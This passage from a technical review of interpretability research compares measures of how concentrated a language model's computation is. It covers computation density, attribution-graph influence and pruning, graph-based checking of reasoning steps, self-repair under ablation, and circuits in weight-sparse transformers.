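Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard in *Sparse or Dense?* by asking how much of a model is needed to reproduce its probabilities for every possible next token. They tested 13 language models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 5,000 passages of about 20 words.

An edge in their graph is a skip connection, an MLP or the contribution of one attention head from one token to another. Starting from the output, they kept each connected edge whose contribution was larger than a threshold. They varied the threshold and measured the error at each size as half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and the new probabilities. The area under the resulting curve is the computation density:

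$$\rho = \int_0^1 \text{error}(s)\, ds$$

where $s$ is the fraction of edges kept. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density would be 0.5. If it reached 0 with only a tenth of the edges, the density would be 0.05.

For OLMo2-7B, the error fell roughly in a straight line as more edges were included, with no point at which a small set of edges suddenly became sufficient. On average, 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, but reproducing all the probabilities required most of the edges. The other models also needed a large proportion of their edges.

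These sizes are upper limits, since the method ranks edges by the size of their contributions rather than by their effect on the output, and a better ranking might find smaller sets. Still, Kervadec and colleagues provide good evidence against the assumption that a few edges usually perform all the computation.

The density also varied with the input. Passages that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others. Rare tokens required more edges, while a longer context often required a smaller proportion of the edges. These results are closer to what Du and colleagues had hoped to find with path entropy, although path entropy measures how the gradient is spread rather than how many edges a model needs.

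### Influence in attribution graphs

Other researchers use learned features as nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The attribution graph for a prompt contains its tokens, the active features, the likely outputs, and error nodes for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

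Holding the attention proportions and normalization fixed makes each feature's input a linear function of earlier features. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the sum of all linear paths from the source to the target through attention heads and skip connections. Backpropagation with the nonlinear parts held constant computes this sum. Each edge therefore combines many paths, some of which may cancel.

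To find a feature's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all the edges entering the same node. If $w_{ts}$ is the weight from $s$ to $t$,

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\lvert w_{ts} \rvert}{\sum_{s'} \lvert w_{ts'} \rvert}, \qquad B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $A^k$ are the totals over all paths with exactly $k$ edges, so $B$ covers paths of every length. The series stops because the graph has no cycles. Computing $B$ is a sum-product calculation on non-negative numbers. One backward sweep from an output gives the same influences on that output without inverting a matrix.

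Because of the normalization, these influences aren't shares of the total absolute path weight. If we use the local derivatives in the running example as edge weights, both edges into $y$ have size 1, so each gets 1/2. The edges into $c$ become 3/4 and 1/4, and those into $d$ become 1/5 and 4/5.

| Path | Share of total absolute weight | Normalized strength |
|---|---|---|
| via $a$, $c$ | 0.333 | 0.375 |
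| via $a$, $d$ | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| via $b$, $c$ | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| via $b$, $d$ | 0.444 | 0.400 |

The normalized strengths are the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the output and moves backward, choosing each incoming edge with probability $A_{ts}$. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. We can also compute the entropy of these probabilities with the expectation semiring. Here it is 1.22 nats, close to the original path entropy of 1.21.

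### How small the pruned graphs are

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the outputs, where each output counts in proportion to its probability. Keep the highest-ranked nodes until they account for 80% of all node influence.
2. Recalculate the influences on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its normalized weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

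This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the size of the graph depended on the first threshold as follows:

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the proportion of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from pruned nodes or errors.

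The 80% is a share of total node influence, which can differ from the share of path strength because a path contributes to the influence of every node along it. In the running example, the middle nodes have influences of 0.475 for $a$, 0.525 for $b$, and 0.5 each for $c$ and $d$. Dropping $a$ keeps 76% of the node influence but only the two paths through $b$, which have 52.5% of the path strength. The gap can be larger on longer paths, because dropping any node removes every path through it.

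The choice of features also affects the result. On the same model, the average path length was 3.7 with ordinary transcoders, which have separate features for each layer, and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. For one prompt, the ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer.

Like RelP, the graphs leave out what determines where the model attends. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows a direct route from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". A graph can therefore look concentrated only because the method excludes the paths through queries and keys.

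### Testing the influences

Ameisen and colleagues checked the influences by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the output was a better predictor of how much the output changed than its activation or its direct edge to the output. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the earlier feature's influence on the later one and the effect of switching off the earlier one was 0.72.

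This strongly supports using sum-product influence to judge which features matter, but part of the agreement may be automatic. When attention is held fixed, the effect along a direct edge will almost certainly appear, because the edge was calculated from the same linear weights. The test is more informative for effects that pass through other features.

A separate test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the version with transcoder features. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, which is a problem for long paths.

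### Graph statistics and reasoning errors

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote while solving a problem. They then trained a classifier to predict from the graph's statistics whether the step was correct.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. On arithmetic, the classifier reached 92.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best method that didn't use the graphs. It reached 70.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62.6%, and 75.9% on logical expressions, compared with 58.8%.

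The statistics fell into three groups. Removing each group in turn from the arithmetic classifier had these effects:

| Statistics removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 92.5% |
| activations and influences of individual features | 88.3% |
| overall figures, such as the number of active features and the output probability | 89.6% |
| shape of the graph, such as its density, hubs and connections | 90.9% |

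The shape of the graph contributed the least. The other groups may contain most of the same information, but the result is still discouraging for path statistics, which also summarize how a graph is connected.

The signs of a wrong step also didn't carry over well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on logical expressions. So wrong steps were not consistently more concentrated or more distributed than correct ones.

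Zhao and colleagues corrected some of the model's errors. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When they switched off one highly active feature associated with multiplication, the model reached the correct answer, 147. This confirms that the feature contributed to the error, but not that the graph's overall shape did.

Concentration can also accompany a mistake. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces errors on realistic benchmarks. For one wrong answer in mathematics, it reports that most of the attribution went through a few paths from the marker that opens the text, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. Low path entropy in such a case would be a sign that the model had ignored the evidence.

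### Backup components

Ablation can mislead too, because when one component stops working, another may take over part of its job. Ameisen and colleagues mention this effect, called self-repair, as a reason why switching off a feature might have less effect than its influence suggests.

A small example shows why the gradient graph gives no warning of it. Suppose a main unit has the value $u$, and the output is

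$$y = u + \max(0,\, 1 - u)$$

The second term is a backup that is active only when $u$ is below 1. At $u = 1.5$ it is inactive and its local derivative is 0, so only the direct path from $u$ has non-zero weight. The path entropy is therefore 0, and the computation looks as concentrated as possible.

If we replace $u$ with 0, the backup switches on and the output falls by only 0.5, to 1, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 1.5. If we also hold the backup at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows that the main unit was producing the whole output before the ablation.

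A small effect after ablation doesn't prove that a component was unimportant in the original computation. Deletion experiments such as Veit and colleagues' on residual networks have the same problem, because the remaining modules may compensate for the missing one as well as share its computation. Comparing an ordinary ablation with one that holds the later components fixed would help distinguish compensation from shared computation.

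### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another way to study concentration is to train for it. In *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit had to keep the task loss below a chosen limit while every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. At any given task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

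Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary, at least on these examples. This is a stronger result than showing that a model stays accurate when only a few components are kept, because it rules out the kind of redundancy seen in the hundred-unit network.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type to the end of the string.

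Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake. Correctly predicting new errors from a circuit is much more convincing evidence for it than only reproducing known answers.

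A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Two of these models with the same pretraining loss can use circuits of very different sizes, so the spread of a computation depends on training as well as on the task. These results don't show that dense models contain undiscovered circuits that are equally small. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and their circuits for more complex tasks are harder to understand.

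### Testing path entropy against ablation

The experiments use "distributed" in several senses:

| Measurement | What "distributed" would mean |
|---|---|
| Path entropy, or the top path's share | many paths share the absolute path weight at this input |
| Accuracy when only a few components remain | no small set can choose the right answer |
| Computation density | no small set of edges can reproduce all the output probabilities |
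| Damage when a few components are removed | no small set is indispensable |
| Size of a pruned attribution graph | many learned features share the influence |

Path entropy would be more useful if it predicted one of the results of intervention. Du and colleagues compared it with task difficulty, but ablation would be a more direct test. The agreement sentences would be suitable, with the graph's nodes and the sentence length held fixed:

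1. For each sentence, calculate the path entropy and the effective numbers of paths for $q = 2$ and $q = \infty$.
2. Rank the edges by their share of the total absolute path weight.
3. Keep the highest-ranked edges and give the others the values they would have in a matching sentence with the opposite subject number. Find the smallest set that preserves 90% of the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs.
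4. Check whether sentences with higher path entropy need more edges.

The comparison should control for the original score difference, since a sentence that is easy for the model might need fewer edges regardless of its entropy. It should also include random sets of edges and an untrained network of the same size. Repeating the test with average values instead of values from another sentence would show how much the result depends on the type of ablation.

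A more precise version would intervene on individual paths, because removing a node, as in the LSTM experiment, blocks every path through it. To isolate one path, we can send a changed value along its edges while every other edge carries its original value. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of circuit discovery that isolates the effects of paths. A large network has too many paths to test them all, but a sample of strong and weak ones would be enough to see whether path weights predict the effects.

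For a very small change, a path's effect must match its weight, because that is what a derivative measures. Increasing the change gradually would show the size at which the weight stops predicting the effect. If path entropy predicted the results of small changes but not of complete replacement, saturation or backup components could be responsible.

Sparse transformers would be a good place to start, because their circuits are small enough to list and check every path. However, these models could also contain neurons split into identical copies, which raises the path entropy and may increase the number of neurons that the ablation test needs to keep. Duplicate neurons could therefore explain part of a correlation between entropy and circuit size, so researchers would need to merge near-copies and repeat the test.
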